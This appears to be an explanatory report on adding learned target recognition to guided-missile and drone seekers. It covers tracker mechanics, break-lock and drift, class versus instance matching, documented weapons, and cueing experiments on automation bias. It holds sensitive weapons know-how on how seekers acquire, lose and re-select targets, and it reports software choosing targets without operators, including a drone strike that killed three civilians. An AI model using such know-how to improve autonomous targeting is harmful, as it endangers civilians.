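# Adding learned target recognition to missile seekers that an operator locks onto a target

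## What does a seeker do when an operator locks it onto a target?

A seeker is the sensor and software in a guided weapon's nose that find and follow the target. In an imaging seeker, the sensor is a visible-light or infrared camera. An operator views the camera's picture, places a marker on an object and locks the seeker onto it. The software then keeps the weapon heading for the marked object. Bombs and missiles have worked this way since the Vietnam War.

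For most of that time the software followed a patch of the picture without classifying what was in it, and only the operator could tell a tank from a bus. Arms makers are now adding automatic target recognition, software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". Learned recognition, the newer kind, gets its rules from training on example images rather than relying on features that engineers wrote by hand, as older kinds did.

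The change matters for arms control because, with older weapons, a person picks the object and the machine only flies at it. Recognition software can take over parts of the picking. How much it takes over depends on when in the engagement it is used, so this section follows one engagement with an older seeker from start to finish.

### From cross hairs to impact

*Open loop seeker aiming guiding system*, a US Army patent filing by Miller and Currie, describes the ordinary sequence before presenting an improvement. The operator surveys the area with a separate device, such as a radar or binoculars, and picks a target. The operator then switches on the missile's seeker, and the display changes to the picture from the missile's camera. The operator moves electronic cross hairs onto the target with a joystick or light pen, and the camera's gimbal, a pivoting mount, turns until the target is in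 the middle of the picture. The operator pulls the trigger to launch the missile and then has "no further interaction or control".

On many weapons the marker is a gate, a small box that the operator fits around the object. The tracker, the software that follows the chosen region from one image to the next, ignores everything outside the gate. The last human judgement in the sequence comes before release, when the operator checks on the display that the gate is staying on the object.

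In flight, the seeker repeats a short loop. The camera delivers a new frame, the tracker finds the chosen region in it, and the gimbal turns to re-centre that region. The guidance computer converts the angle between the camera and the missile body into steering commands. The loop continues until the missile hits what Miller and Currie call "a target having the image being tracked", which is normally, but not necessarily, the thing the operator picked.

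With three American weapons, the operator locks the seeker onto the target before launch. Walleye was a glide bomb with a television camera in its nose. The pilot locked it onto the target and released it, and the bomb then corrected its own course by comparing the locked image with the current one, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Martin Marietta AGM-62 Walleye I*. Maverick is a rocket-powered missile for use against tanks and other ground targets. With the television-guided version, the pilot selects the target on a cockpit screen, centres the cross hairs, locks on and launches. The U.S. Air Force's *AGM-65 Maverick* fact sheet describes the infrared version as working in much the same way. With Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, the gunner places a cursor over the target and the launch unit passes the lock to the missile before launch, according to its co-manufacturer,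 Lockheed Martin.

All three sequences are lock-on before launch, in which the operator locks the seeker onto a target while the weapon is still on its rail or in its tube. In lock-on after launch, the seeker gets its target during flight, either from an operator watching over a data link or from its own software. A data link can also let the operator change the weapon's course after release, as the pilot could with the larger Walleye II bomb (Vietnam Magazine, 2009).

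Cheap drones also use the old principle. First-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through the onboard camera, often carry a "pixel lock" that takes over for the last stretch of the flight. FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a sales document from the thermal-camera maker, prices simple pixel-lock modules at $100 or less and describes most of them as basic contrast trackers. Once locked, the drone flies straight at the target until it hits or the track fails. FLIR sells a more elaborate product and so has an incentive to criticize the simple ones, but its description closely matches the Army's account of its missiles.

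### What the tracker stores

A contrast tracker finds a spot inside the gate where brightness rises or drops sharply, by more than a set amount, and stores its position. Early analogue seekers stored the position as two voltages, one horizontal and one vertical, which could be the seeker's only record of its target. When the camera scans the next frame, the circuit finds the spot again and sends the difference between the old and new positions to the gimbal as a correction.

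Maverick's tracker measured the whole patch of contrast and steered for its centre, and its gate widened as the missile approached and the patch grew in the picture. This avoided the loss of precision that the simplest contrast seekers suffer close to the target, where a spot that covered one pixel at long range covers dozens.

The patent *Correlation tracker breaklock detection* describes the usual form of correlation tracker, which averages recent frames into a small reference image and then finds the shift at which each new frame best matches it. This method suits targets without a clear outline of their own, such as one section of a long building, where a contrast tracker has no separate patch to follow.

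Neither kind of tracker can classify its target as a tank or a bus. If a tank, a bus and a patch of shadow are equally dark against a pale road, a contrast tracker stores only a position and perhaps a size for each. A correlation tracker stores a pattern, which differs between a bus and a tank, but it compares that pattern only with later frames of the same scene. It contains no pictures of other buses and no list of classes, so it can't identify the object in the gate as a bus or detect when that is no longer true.

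Infrared helps somewhat, because a running engine stands out against cool ground and few natural objects look similar. However, a bus with its engine running also stands out.

A seeker that tracks by correlation can also recognize targets, depending on which reference image it stores. An image taken from the scene at the moment of lock only lets the seeker follow that one patch, but if engineers load pictures of tanks in advance, a match begins to mean that the object looks like a tank. The Army was interested in this long before neural networks were practical. *Optical Correlation Seeker*, a US Army Missile Command paper by Christensen and Hartman, proposed a seeker that "recognizes a tank" and presented it as an advance on the smart weapons then just reaching the field, which suggests that those weapons could not already do this.

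### When the lock breaks

Break-lock occurs when the tracker loses the object it was following. Smoke, a wall or a line of trees between the camera and the target can cause it. According to Vietnam Magazine, ground fog, smoke and cloud sometimes prevented the use of Walleye and sometimes only made it less accurate. The National Museum of the USAF adds that the bomb had trouble wherever the target did not stand out from its surroundings. The target can also break the lock by moving. A tank on a pale road gives the tracker a high-contrast spot to follow, but that contrast disappears when the tank drives into low scrub. A vehicle that turns shows the camera another side, which differs in brightness.

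Clutter, meaning other things inside the gate, can also mislead the tracker. One American crew in Vietnam launched a Maverick at what they took for an enemy tank, and it destroyed a large bush nearby. When crews played back video recorded on their aircraft, they found that the tracker could slip onto a shadow almost without their noticing.

That last detail is important because many trackers do not register that they have lost their target. *Performance Evaluation Methodology for Long-Term Visual Object Tracking* (Lukežič, Čehovin Zajc and colleagues, 2019) sorts general-purpose video trackers by how they cope when the target disappears. The simplest report a position for every frame, whether or not the target is in view, and are likely to fail at the first obstruction, because whatever covers the target gets into the stored appearance. Somewhat better ones update that appearance only when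 their confidence is high. Others can report that the target is missing but do not search for it. Only the most capable detect the failure and then look for the target again. The study covers ordinary video, not missiles, but the scale applies well enough to seekers, and a classical seeker belongs near the bottom. Even detecting break-lock requires an additional mechanism, which is the subject of the patent on correlation trackers.

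After break-lock, a classical seeker has few options. It can coast, meaning the software predicts the target's position from its recent motion and keeps the weapon on that course in case the target reappears there. *SDG-Track* (2025), a system for following drones with a steerable camera, uses motion prediction this way to smooth over brief losses. Coasting works for short gaps and steady targets, but if the vehicle brakes behind the trees, the prediction is wrong and the weapon may miss.

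The tracker can also drift, which means it settles on some other patch of the picture. Drift occurs because the tracker's stored picture needs refreshing as the weapon closes in and the target's appearance changes, but each refresh can also let in pixels that do not belong to the target. *BackTrack* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023) traces drift to poor-quality new reference pictures and badly timed refreshes. Slow obstruction is especially bad. *Visual Tracking with Similarity Matching Ratio* (2012) reports a tracker that held up well on its test videos but failed when something gradually covered the object, because a few foreign pixels entered the stored picture with each frame until they dominated it.

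Suppose an operator locks a seeker onto a truck, and the truck rolls slowly behind a parked bus. The stored picture becomes part truck and part bus, and then all bus. When the truck drives out on the far side, the tracker stays with the bus, and its match score may stay high throughout.

It is hard to say how often this happened in combat. US crews fired 99 Mavericks in the 1972 bombing campaign against North Vietnam, and 88% hit. Mavericks fired in the clear air of the Nevada desert hit at least 90% of the time, year after year. These rates were good for the period, but they do not show how many of the failures came from coasting past the target, drifting to something else or locking onto the wrong object at the start.

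### Drift, substitution and two kinds of match

Substitution means that the seeker moves to a different object from the one the operator chose. Drift can cause this by accident, as with the truck and the bus. It can also happen by design, when the seeker loses the truck, the recognition software finds another object that it classifies as a truck, and the seeker locks onto that. In that case, the people who built the weapon wrote or trained a rule under which the second truck counts as an acceptable target.

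A drifting tracker ends up on whatever is nearby and has suitable brightness or texture, such as a bush, a shadow or a bus. Software that recognises trucks tends to end up on another truck, possibly some distance from where the first one vanished. Nobody wants drift, and engineers have worked for decades to eliminate it. Some commanders might well want the software to switch to a second truck if it belongs to the same enemy convoy, but the software may have no evidence about whose truck it is.

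A more awkward case lies in between, where the designers meant the software to find the original truck and it finds a similar one. Whether that happens depends on whether the software relies on a class match or an instance match. A class match is evidence that an object is of the same kind as the one sought, while an instance match is evidence that it is the same object. If you check only that a suitcase on an airport carousel is black, wheeled, and the right size and make, you have a class match and may take someone else's. The scratch by the handle and your name on the tag give you an instance match.

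Computer vision calls instance matching re-identification. It is the harder of the two tasks because vehicles from one production line look nearly identical. Scratches, loads and markings help if the camera can resolve them. The object's recent position and heading also help, though position alone is weak evidence. For example, under one setting of Miller and Currie's improved seeker, the missile late in its flight would accept any object with a closed outline near the middle of the picture. They conceded a "lower level of confidence" that this was the target the operator had selected.

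### What recognition adds

*Imaging autotracker technology for guided missile systems* (Hammon and Helton, 1991), an overview of US Army research, already listed automatic reacquisition of faint targets in clutter and the choice of a final aimpoint among the main problems under study. Learned recognition offers a new way to approach these problems, and it can be used at three points in the engagement.

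Before lock, learned target recognition can provide aided target cueing, in which the software marks possible targets on the display. The operator still decides which target to lock and places the gate.

After break-lock, learned recognition can reacquire the target, where a classical seeker could only coast, drift or miss. But if it matches only the target's class and not the specific object, the seeker can end up on another object of that class that no person selected. FLIR advertises re-identification for reacquisition and is developing a "push-to-learn" function, in which the operator designates an object and the software learns that object's appearance on the spot.

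Close to impact, recognition software can select the aimpoint, the spot on the target that the weapon steers toward. A contrast seeker steers toward the centre of a bright or dark patch, wherever that is on the vehicle. Software that can distinguish the parts of a vehicle can steer toward one of them. This changes where the weapon strikes without changing which object the operator chose, provided that the object in the gate is still the one the operator selected.

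## Which weapons have gained target recognition, and when?

Weapons could first recognize targets that stand out from their surroundings, such as transmitting radars, ships at sea and large buildings. Recognition of tanks and trucks came much later. Most of the public evidence that cameras and learned software can pick out vehicles for a weapon to attack dates from the 2020s, and much of it comes from companies that sell the technology.

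The US Army's 1991 research aimed to improve how seekers handled a target that somebody had already picked, a more modest goal than having them pick targets. Hammon and Helton explained that infrared sensors were getting sharper, and that the Army would not get the full benefit unless its trackers improved too. They wanted seekers to reacquire targets, select aimpoints, and keep following a target that was partly or intermittently hidden in "dirty battlefield conditions". Software that picks targets reached weapons separately, through sensors that did not require it to interpret a picture.

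### Radars, ships and buildings

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before it attacks. It attacks air-defence radars by homing on the signals they transmit. It has been in service since the 1990s and can attack transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, according to the Ukrainian news item *Без втручання людей* ("Without human intervention", InternetUA, 2026). People decide where and when to send it, and the weapon then selects the radar.

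That makes the Harpy a standard example in debates about autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts accept the example in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), but say it is unclear whether any army has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode. Armies still buy this type of weapon. In early 2024, the Harpy's manufacturer signed two deals, together worth over $145 million, for the newer Harpy NG and the related Harop, European Security & Defence reported.

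The American engineer William Licata wrote in *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) Beyond the Year 2000*, a lecture paper for NATO audiences, that radar-guided anti-ship missiles had also used a simple kind of recognition for years. A distant target may show up as a single bright point. If it is the brightest thing in view, the software only has to check that its brightness passes a threshold. Otherwise, the software has to use other clues, such as movement, flicker or the pattern formed by several points. Licata considered recognizing a target from a point in many ways the hardest recognition problem, because a point has no shape. This kind of recognition works at sea because open water offers few other bright points, but it is a poor way to tell one ship from another.

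Later anti-ship missiles can also do some target selection. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, cites the American LRASM, a long-range missile that can select specific targets among a group of ships. The paper argues from this example that machine selection of targets is an old capability, and the Harpy and the anti-ship missiles support this. Learned recognition could allow a missile to do the same with a camera over land, where civilian vehicles such as buses may also be in view.

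Large buildings came next. In 2000, Licata wrote that part of the field had only recently begun to regard finding a big building or a bridge as a solved problem. Buildings consist mostly of straight edges, so software can find the aimpoint by matching an outline prepared in advance to the edges in the camera's picture. Satellite navigation helps because it gives the missile's direction of approach, and therefore the view to expect. Mission planners choose one particular building, and the software finds the place to hit it. This is close to an instance match, since a building stays at its coordinates and rarely has another with the same outline beside it.

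A tank has no fixed coordinates, and planners can't know which side of it the seeker will see. Licata wrote that the challenge "remains high" with moving or relocatable targets.

### Why missile makers held back

By 2000, developers had been trying for years to sell target recognition to guided missile buyers, an effort Licata judged "largely unsuccessful". He attributed this partly to slow computers, but more to a growing view among customers that recently tested systems fell short of their developers' claims when the tests resembled a modern battlefield.

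His account of the usual development cycle helps explain the gap. A company hires an expert with a favourite algorithm, who builds a simulation and tests it on synthetic pictures, where the expert controls the scene and the angle of view. If that goes well, the company tries the software on pictures from a real sensor on an aircraft, still under fairly controlled conditions. Next it moves the software to a faster computer, which may be too big for the missile. Then the government runs its own test, after which the company most likely changes the algorithm and starts again. How many times the cycle repeats depends on the funders' patience and on whether a new missile programme is in sight.

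Licata also offered a rough formula for the chance that a system finds its target:

P(acquisition) = P(the software covers this kind of target) × P(the image is good enough) × P(the planning data are still current) × P(the operator uses the system correctly)

He warned that nobody had proved the equation and that the four factors depend on one another. The equation still shows how good components can make a disappointing weapon. If the factors were independent and each were 90%, their product would be only about 66%. Developers tended to advertise a figure that assumed the other conditions were met. They sold recognition as a "black box" that could be added to any sensor, but then demanded near-perfect pictures from the sensor.

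Learned recognition replaces the first factor with a similar one, which is whether the target looks enough like something in the training images. The Swedish company Scaleout, a present-day developer, says that camouflage or new kinds of target will degrade its models over time.

Developers promised less as the disappointments accumulated. Licata charted the change, from promises that recognition could "do it all" to the more modest offer of reducing a human operator's workload, as aided target cueing does. Licata expected that a major missile programme might go ahead without any target recognition if the technology was not ready, much as earlier programmes had given up on bad-weather performance when they could not find an affordable radar seeker.

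Licata's 2000 list of approaches included neural networks, so missile engineers knew about learned recognition long before they could use it. He predicted that recognition would succeed first in civilian products, because cheap computers for handling video were coming, and that armed forces might adapt commercial products. That forecast has held up well. In 2026, Ukrainian investigators took apart a Russian drone with recognition software and found a small commercial computer that hobbyists can buy.

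### What the survey of loitering munitions found

Bode (University of Southern Denmark) and Watts (Royal Holloway, University of London) compiled the broadest public record for the years up to 2023, a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions. At least 16 states have acquired these weapons, which come from makers in countries including China, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Bode and Watts used only open sources and catalogued automated functions rather than range, speed and warhead, which earlier studies had covered.

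Makers advertise most of the 24 weapons as having a "human in the loop", meaning that an operator must authorise a strike on a target the system has designated, watches the flight over a two-way data link, and can call off the attack. Bode and Watts accept that weapons fitting this description, in which a person releases the force, do not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons. But they doubt that a person in this position always exercises much judgement, and warn that control could become "more nominal than meaningful".

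The April 2023 catalogue found references to AI for only two of its 24 weapons, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2, and concluded that loitering munitions then in the field used AI "to a very limited extent". This is a useful baseline because makers keen to sell would probably have mentioned learned recognition more often if it had been common in these weapons by then.

The finding isn't enough to establish what the Lancet does. A reference to AI could mean that software marks vehicles on the operator's screen, finds a vehicle again after the seeker loses lock, or selects one without the operator. These functions leave the operator with very different amounts of control. Bode and Watts raise the same problem, writing that gaps in the data have a "fundamental impact" on what anyone can know about human control over these weapons. They ask states to publish more about how the weapons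 work and how operators train.

### Spike and Switchblade

Spike is a family of Israeli guided missiles made by Rafael, ranging from a short-range weapon that one soldier can carry to the Spike NLOS, which flies tens of kilometres. In *AI-Powered Loitering Munition Systems Set New Standard for Battlefield Autonomy*, Egozi reported that Rafael had announced AI upgrades across the family together with a new loitering weapon, the L-Spike, which can fly for up to half an hour. Egozi's Israeli sources say that weapons with this kind of software "autonomously detect, track and engage targets" and can also rank threats.

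The same article lists mid-flight aborts and re-targeting, which sound like operator functions. Both could be true of one weapon in different modes, or of different members of the family. Egozi does not say which missile has which function, and names no army that has received the new software. The article presents Lithuania's recent choice of the Spike LR as a sign of demand, but that choice is little evidence about target recognition. The loitering version deserves more attention than the rest because its software can encounter many possible targets in half an hour over an area, whereas a missile that arrives within seconds encounters few objects besides the one it was aimed at.

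Egozi also mentions two loitering munitions from Israel Aerospace Industries, the Mini Harpy and the Rotem, which can run either fully autonomously or with a human in the loop. Who selects the target depends on the setting the crew uses.

Rafael links the Spike NLOS to Fire Weaver, a battlefield network that collects information from many sensors and picks the best-placed weapon to attack each target. European Security & Defence describes the targets as ones that friendly forces have already located, so Fire Weaver automates the choice of weapon, not target recognition. The two are easy to confuse, especially when a brochure uses "AI" for both.

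The sales of the Switchblade, an American loitering munition made by AeroVironment, are far better documented than its software. The US Army signed a five-year contract in August 2024 with a ceiling of $990 million. Another contract in September, worth almost $55 million, covered Switchblades for Lithuania, Romania and Sweden. The Pentagon also included over 1,000 of the larger Switchblade 600 in its push to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems. Ukraine has used Switchblades in combat, and the versions for the three European buyers include changes based on that experience. European Security & Defence, which reported all of this, did not describe the changes or mention target recognition. The orders don't show whether an operator or software selects the weapon's targets.

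### The Swedish test of January 2026

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden and detected several objects. Without a person picking the target, it ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with explosives. InternetUA, retelling a TechRadar report, identifies the drone as BAE Systems' ALMA and its software as Scaleout's.

People still defined the mission, set the limits within which the software could act and pressed the button to start. A pilot stood by, connected to the drone throughout, but did not intervene. According to the headline of the original TechRadar report, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

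The drone selected the target itself, in a strict sense. With lock-on before launch, the operator picks out a particular object. Here, people supplied an area and a rule for ranking kinds of object, and the target depended on what was there when the drone arrived. The standby pilot could presumably have stopped the attack, but that is a smaller role than choosing the target, and an army facing heavy jamming would have to do without the pilot's connection to the drone. Resistance to jamming is the main military attraction of this approach.

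Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the developer's own account of an Arctic strike demonstration, adds that the software updates its target ranking during the flight, so the drone can react "without operator intervention" if a higher-priority target comes into view. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. A change of target in flight follows the ranking rule and is not substitution, because no operator chose the first target.

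The two accounts differ in some details. Scaleout names a different aircraft, the Airolit S1, and lists the target types as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, with no engineering vehicle. It also describes a mission with no network connection, whereas the press account has a connection open the whole time. They may describe separate flights, since both place the work at Karlskoga, where BAE Systems Bofors held a three-day winter event for about 20 start-ups and technology companies. InternetUA noted that the host's press release about the event did not mention the strike.

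The test provides good evidence of feasibility but little of reliability. Scaleout reports that heavy fog "challenged" its detection models, but gives no count of missed or mistaken detections. A test range also has little of the ordinary traffic that makes recognition dangerous. Ranking an armoured vehicle first in a list of military objects is much easier than finding it on a road that civilians are using.

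In an American demonstration the same month, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator commanded three strike drones, which destroyed three separate targets, according to Prus in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. Auterion, the drone-software company behind the demonstration, was advertising how many weapons one person could direct, whereas Scaleout was advertising that the drone could operate without a person, although it too says that customers can set its software to different levels of autonomy.

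### Strike drones in Ukraine

Learned recognition has spread fastest in the war in Ukraine, where it is also hardest to count. Auterion has shipped over 30,000 of its Skynode Strike kits to Ukraine, according to Defense and Munitions. The figure indicates strong demand for drones that can steer themselves, but it isn't a count of drones that recognise targets, because the magazine does not explain what the kits do, and a simple pixel lock can also steer a drone.

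*Stop Saying "AI"* distinguishes two uses of autonomy in the last stretch of an attack. In one, software makes the final selection within narrow limits that people have already set. In the other, software takes over because jamming or distance has cut the connection to the operator. The difference matters when reading reports from Ukraine, because a drone that loses its link after a pilot has locked it onto a truck may only be finishing the pilot's attack, while a drone that takes off without a target has to find one.

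One reported Ukrainian test clearly fits the second description. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that ten drones cut their own communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck with no human part in the final decision. Small Wars Journal (2026) examined his account, which Kyiv has not confirmed. It also reported that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage and that Kokhanovskyy wants them changed. The government has a reason to stay silent, since the test may have broken its own rules. The Swedish test makes the claim plausible, but the only public witness is a manufacturer who would gain from wider acceptance of such weapons.

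The evidence is better for a Russian attack, because investigators had the wreckage. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays the findings of The New York Times, which drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who had examined the remains. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that investigators could read the drone's unencrypted object-recognition software.

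Staples (2026) reports in *The AI drone that killed on its own* that Russian operators sent the drone to the gas station, where its software selected propane tanks, a kind of object it had learned to identify. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, so nobody could have guided the drone at the end. It missed the tanks, hit a wall and exploded, killing people sheltering nearby.

People chose the gas station, and that choice created most of the danger to anyone there. The software chose which object at the station to fly into, so headlines saying the drone "chose its own target" were only half right. According to Staples, the software recognised the tanks correctly and the deaths resulted from a miss. A human pilot with the same orders might have killed the same people. But the software removed the final chance for a pilot watching the video to see people taking shelter and turn away.

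The Insider and Staples both rely on the New York Times investigation, so the three articles are less independent than they seem. The experts also worked for or alongside one side in the war. Even so, software recovered from a wreck is much stronger evidence than a brochure or a developer's interview. It shows what targets the weapon was designed to recognize, which outside observers have not been able to determine for the Lancet.

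The table below rates only the evidence for the recognition function, so a weapon in wide service, such as Switchblade, can still have a very low rating or none.

| Weapon | Date | Added function | Who selects the target | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | In service since the 1990s | Finds and homes on radar transmitters | Software, in an area that people choose | Strong for the capability; unclear whether any army has used the autonomous mode |
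| Anti-ship missiles, including LRASM | Simple forms well before 2000; LRASM later | Finds ships; LRASM can select among several | Software, within limits that people set | Good; technical overviews agree |
| Missiles against large buildings | Around 2000 | Matches an expected outline and finds the aimpoint | Mission planners | Moderate; Licata describes the method but names no weapon |
| Lancet-3 and Kargu-2 | By April 2023 | AI of an unspecified kind | Not established | Weak; Bode and Watts found references only |
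| Switchblade 300 and 600 | Large orders in 2024 | None described in reports of the orders | Not established by those reports | None from the orders, though fielding is well documented |
| Spike family and L-Spike | Undated announcement | Detects, tracks and ranks targets | Unclear; claims point both ways | Weak; Rafael's claims in the trade press |
| Mini Harpy and Rotem | Undated claims | AI detection and targeting | Software or operator, depending on the mode | Weak; a brief trade-press mention |
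| Auterion kits in Ukraine | By 2026 | Not specified | Not established | None for recognition; the figure of 30,000 counts shipments |
| Swedish test drone | January 2026 | Ranks objects and attacks the highest | Software, within limits that people set | Moderate; the developer and the press differ on details |
| Molniya | July 6, 2026 | Recognises a trained type of object at the destination | Operators chose the gas station; software chose the tanks | Fairly strong; investigators read the software |
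| Ten Ukrainian drones | Reported in August 2026 | Searches for and attacks targets | Software | Weak; one developer's claim, unconfirmed by Kyiv |

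## Who chooses the target when software suggests it first?

Aided target cueing, in which software marks possible targets before the operator locks onto one, is the most limited use of recognition in a guided weapon. US policy treats it as compatible with the operator selecting the target. But the marks influence where the operator looks, and an operator who accepts every mark has little part in the choice. Psychologists have measured how people respond to such cues, mostly in simulators and often with soldiers, and their results only partly support either the sellers of cueing or its critics.

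### From detection to lock

Without software to suggest targets, people search the image by eye. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes soldiers manually monitoring a drone's video feed over large areas, which Army researchers want to speed up with software.

The software detects regions of the picture that might contain an object and scores each one by how closely it resembles the classes it was trained on, such as "tank" or "truck". It then draws a box on the display around each object that scores above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.60, a vehicle that scores 0.61 gets a box, while one that scores 0.59 is left unmarked. The operator looks at a marked object, judges whether it is a proper target, and either locks the seeker onto it or moves on. If the operator locks on, the tracker works as it would after any other lock.

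The software marks possible targets before the operator does anything, and each step leading to those marks can remove options. A vehicle that the software fails to detect never gets a score. Software trained only on military classes has no category for a bus, so it must either leave the bus unmarked or mislabel it. The software then drops candidates that score below a threshold. Engineers or commanders set that threshold, so it is a human decision about targets, but they make it before anyone has seen the scene.

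How much the software's suggestions limit the operator depends on the controls. An operator who sees the full image and can place the gate anywhere can still lock onto an unmarked object, though unmarked objects are easier to overlook. If the controls only let the operator choose among marked objects, the operator cannot pick anything the software left out.

### Why half the marks can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 objects pass through the camera's view, 50 of which are real targets, and the software marks 90% of the targets and 5% of the other objects. These are round numbers for illustration, since real rates vary with the sensor and the scene, especially in infrared. The software would mark 45 targets and about 48 other objects, so about 49% of its marks would be correct.

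The general formula, where p is the share of objects that are real targets, is:

share of marks that are correct = 0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p))

| Real targets among the objects in view | Marks that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The software is the same in every row of the table. A test range stocked with military vehicles belongs near the top and a road full of ordinary traffic near the bottom, so an operator who learned on the range that the marks are nearly always right would be badly misled on the road.

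Raising the threshold makes more of the marks correct but leaves more real targets unmarked. Suppose a stricter setting marks 80% of real targets and 1% of other objects. If 50 of 1,000 objects are real targets, about 81% of the marks are now correct, but the number of real targets without a mark doubles from five to ten. Someone has to decide which error is worse, and a commander short of missiles may decide differently from people driving on the road.

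### Faster search, and what people overlook

Cueing is meant to help operators find targets faster and miss fewer of them. There is good evidence that operators do find targets faster with it, at least when the search is hard and the cues are reliable.

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports an experiment in which 16 people, eight of them from the US military, looked for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on three walls. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. On some trials an arrow pointed towards the object and became a lock-on marker once the object came into view. The arrow appeared for every tank, no soldiers and half of the mines, so the mines allow a fair comparison between cued and uncued targets. People found the cued mines much faster, but they were no more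 accurate because they found nearly all the mines with or without the arrow.

One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, which never had a cue. The researchers told participants to give it priority over everything else and made it stand out more from the background than the other objects. Participants found the device 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier and 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank. Tanks and soldiers also look different, so the cue may not explain the whole difference. Each trial also ended as soon as the participant reported one object, so anyone who reported the tank first had no chance to find the device. That is still a fair model of the danger with a weapon, since an operator with a good mark on the screen has little reason to keep looking.

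Later experiments found similar effects. In a follow-up by Yeh and Wickens, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone with cues that were correct either 100% or 75% of the time. Cueing again helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, and both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, reports that relevant cues impaired the search for uncued targets, including in virtual reality.

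*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) did not find this narrowing of attention. In its experiment, 40 active-duty soldiers guarded a virtual checkpoint, where they had to decide whether to shoot an approaching figure in camouflage and report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Marks on the approaching figure made almost no difference to how often the soldiers noticed the civilian. But the civilian appeared on about 80% of trials, so the soldiers were expecting one. People seem to overlook things beside a mark when they are not expecting them, such as a bus pulling up next to a marked truck.

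The marks did not help these soldiers tell friend from enemy either. The soldiers got friendly figures wrong 31% of the time and enemy figures 15% of the time, and the marks made no reliable overall difference. This is unsurprising, since the marks showed where a person was but not whose side the person was on, just as a box labelled "truck" doesn't show whose truck it is.

Evidence that cueing reduces missed targets is weaker than evidence that it makes people faster. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the seabed. The participants searched sonar images for a particular type of object, with and without dashed circles around likely targets. They found 79.4% of the targets with the circles and 78.7% without. Sessions with circles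 averaged 103 minutes, compared with 89 without, though the evidence for a real difference was weak. Participants had to click on each circle and accept or reject it, which took up some of the time the circles might have saved.

These results are reasonably consistent. A reliable arrow greatly helps someone scanning three walls for one hidden object, but circles that are often wrong do little for a trained sonar analyst with up to three hours to search. Graybeal, a psychologist at an Army research centre, found that soldiers benefited substantially from cues when searching, but less when the cue appeared some distance from the threat. A missile operator is probably closer to the hurried searcher than to the sonar analyst, so cueing may well speed up the operator's search, but it may also make the operator less likely to notice anything else in the scene.

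### When choosing becomes approving

Critics worry more about what happens after the software marks a target than about its search for one. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which people treat a machine's fast answer as already checked. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants.

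Critics most often cite Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of suspected combatants in Gaza. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a paper that refers to reports of operators approving Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that the early reporting was likely incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, the important human decision was where to set the confidence threshold, which moves the choice away from the person looking at the individual target. The threshold could still let through people wrongly identified as combatants.

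Experiments can test the operator's contribution more directly by comparing how often people accept correct and wrong marks. If the two rates are equal, the operator's approval adds nothing. In the sonar experiment, rested participants accepted about 78% of the correct circles and 27% of the wrong ones, so they were exercising judgement. At those rates, an operator shown the 93 marks in the earlier example would accept about 35 real targets and 13 other objects, raising the share of correct choices from 49% to about 73%. This is only a rough indication, because sonar isn't a missile camera and people may change their habits when most marks are wrong. It still suggests that the operator's check matters a good deal but leaves many errors in place.

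Staying awake for 24 hours did not change those acceptance rates much, but it raised people's confidence in their false detections from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Smith and colleagues ran no late-night session without the circles, so their results can't show whether the circles protected anyone from the effects of fatigue.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 West Point cadets and 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age for automation bias. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was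 right. For trials in which it was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates the rates at about 8% and 18%.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust much more common than overreliance. That figure looks too high. The paper says it covers only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the 516 cadet trials roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). The 45% therefore probably includes many trials in which people had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

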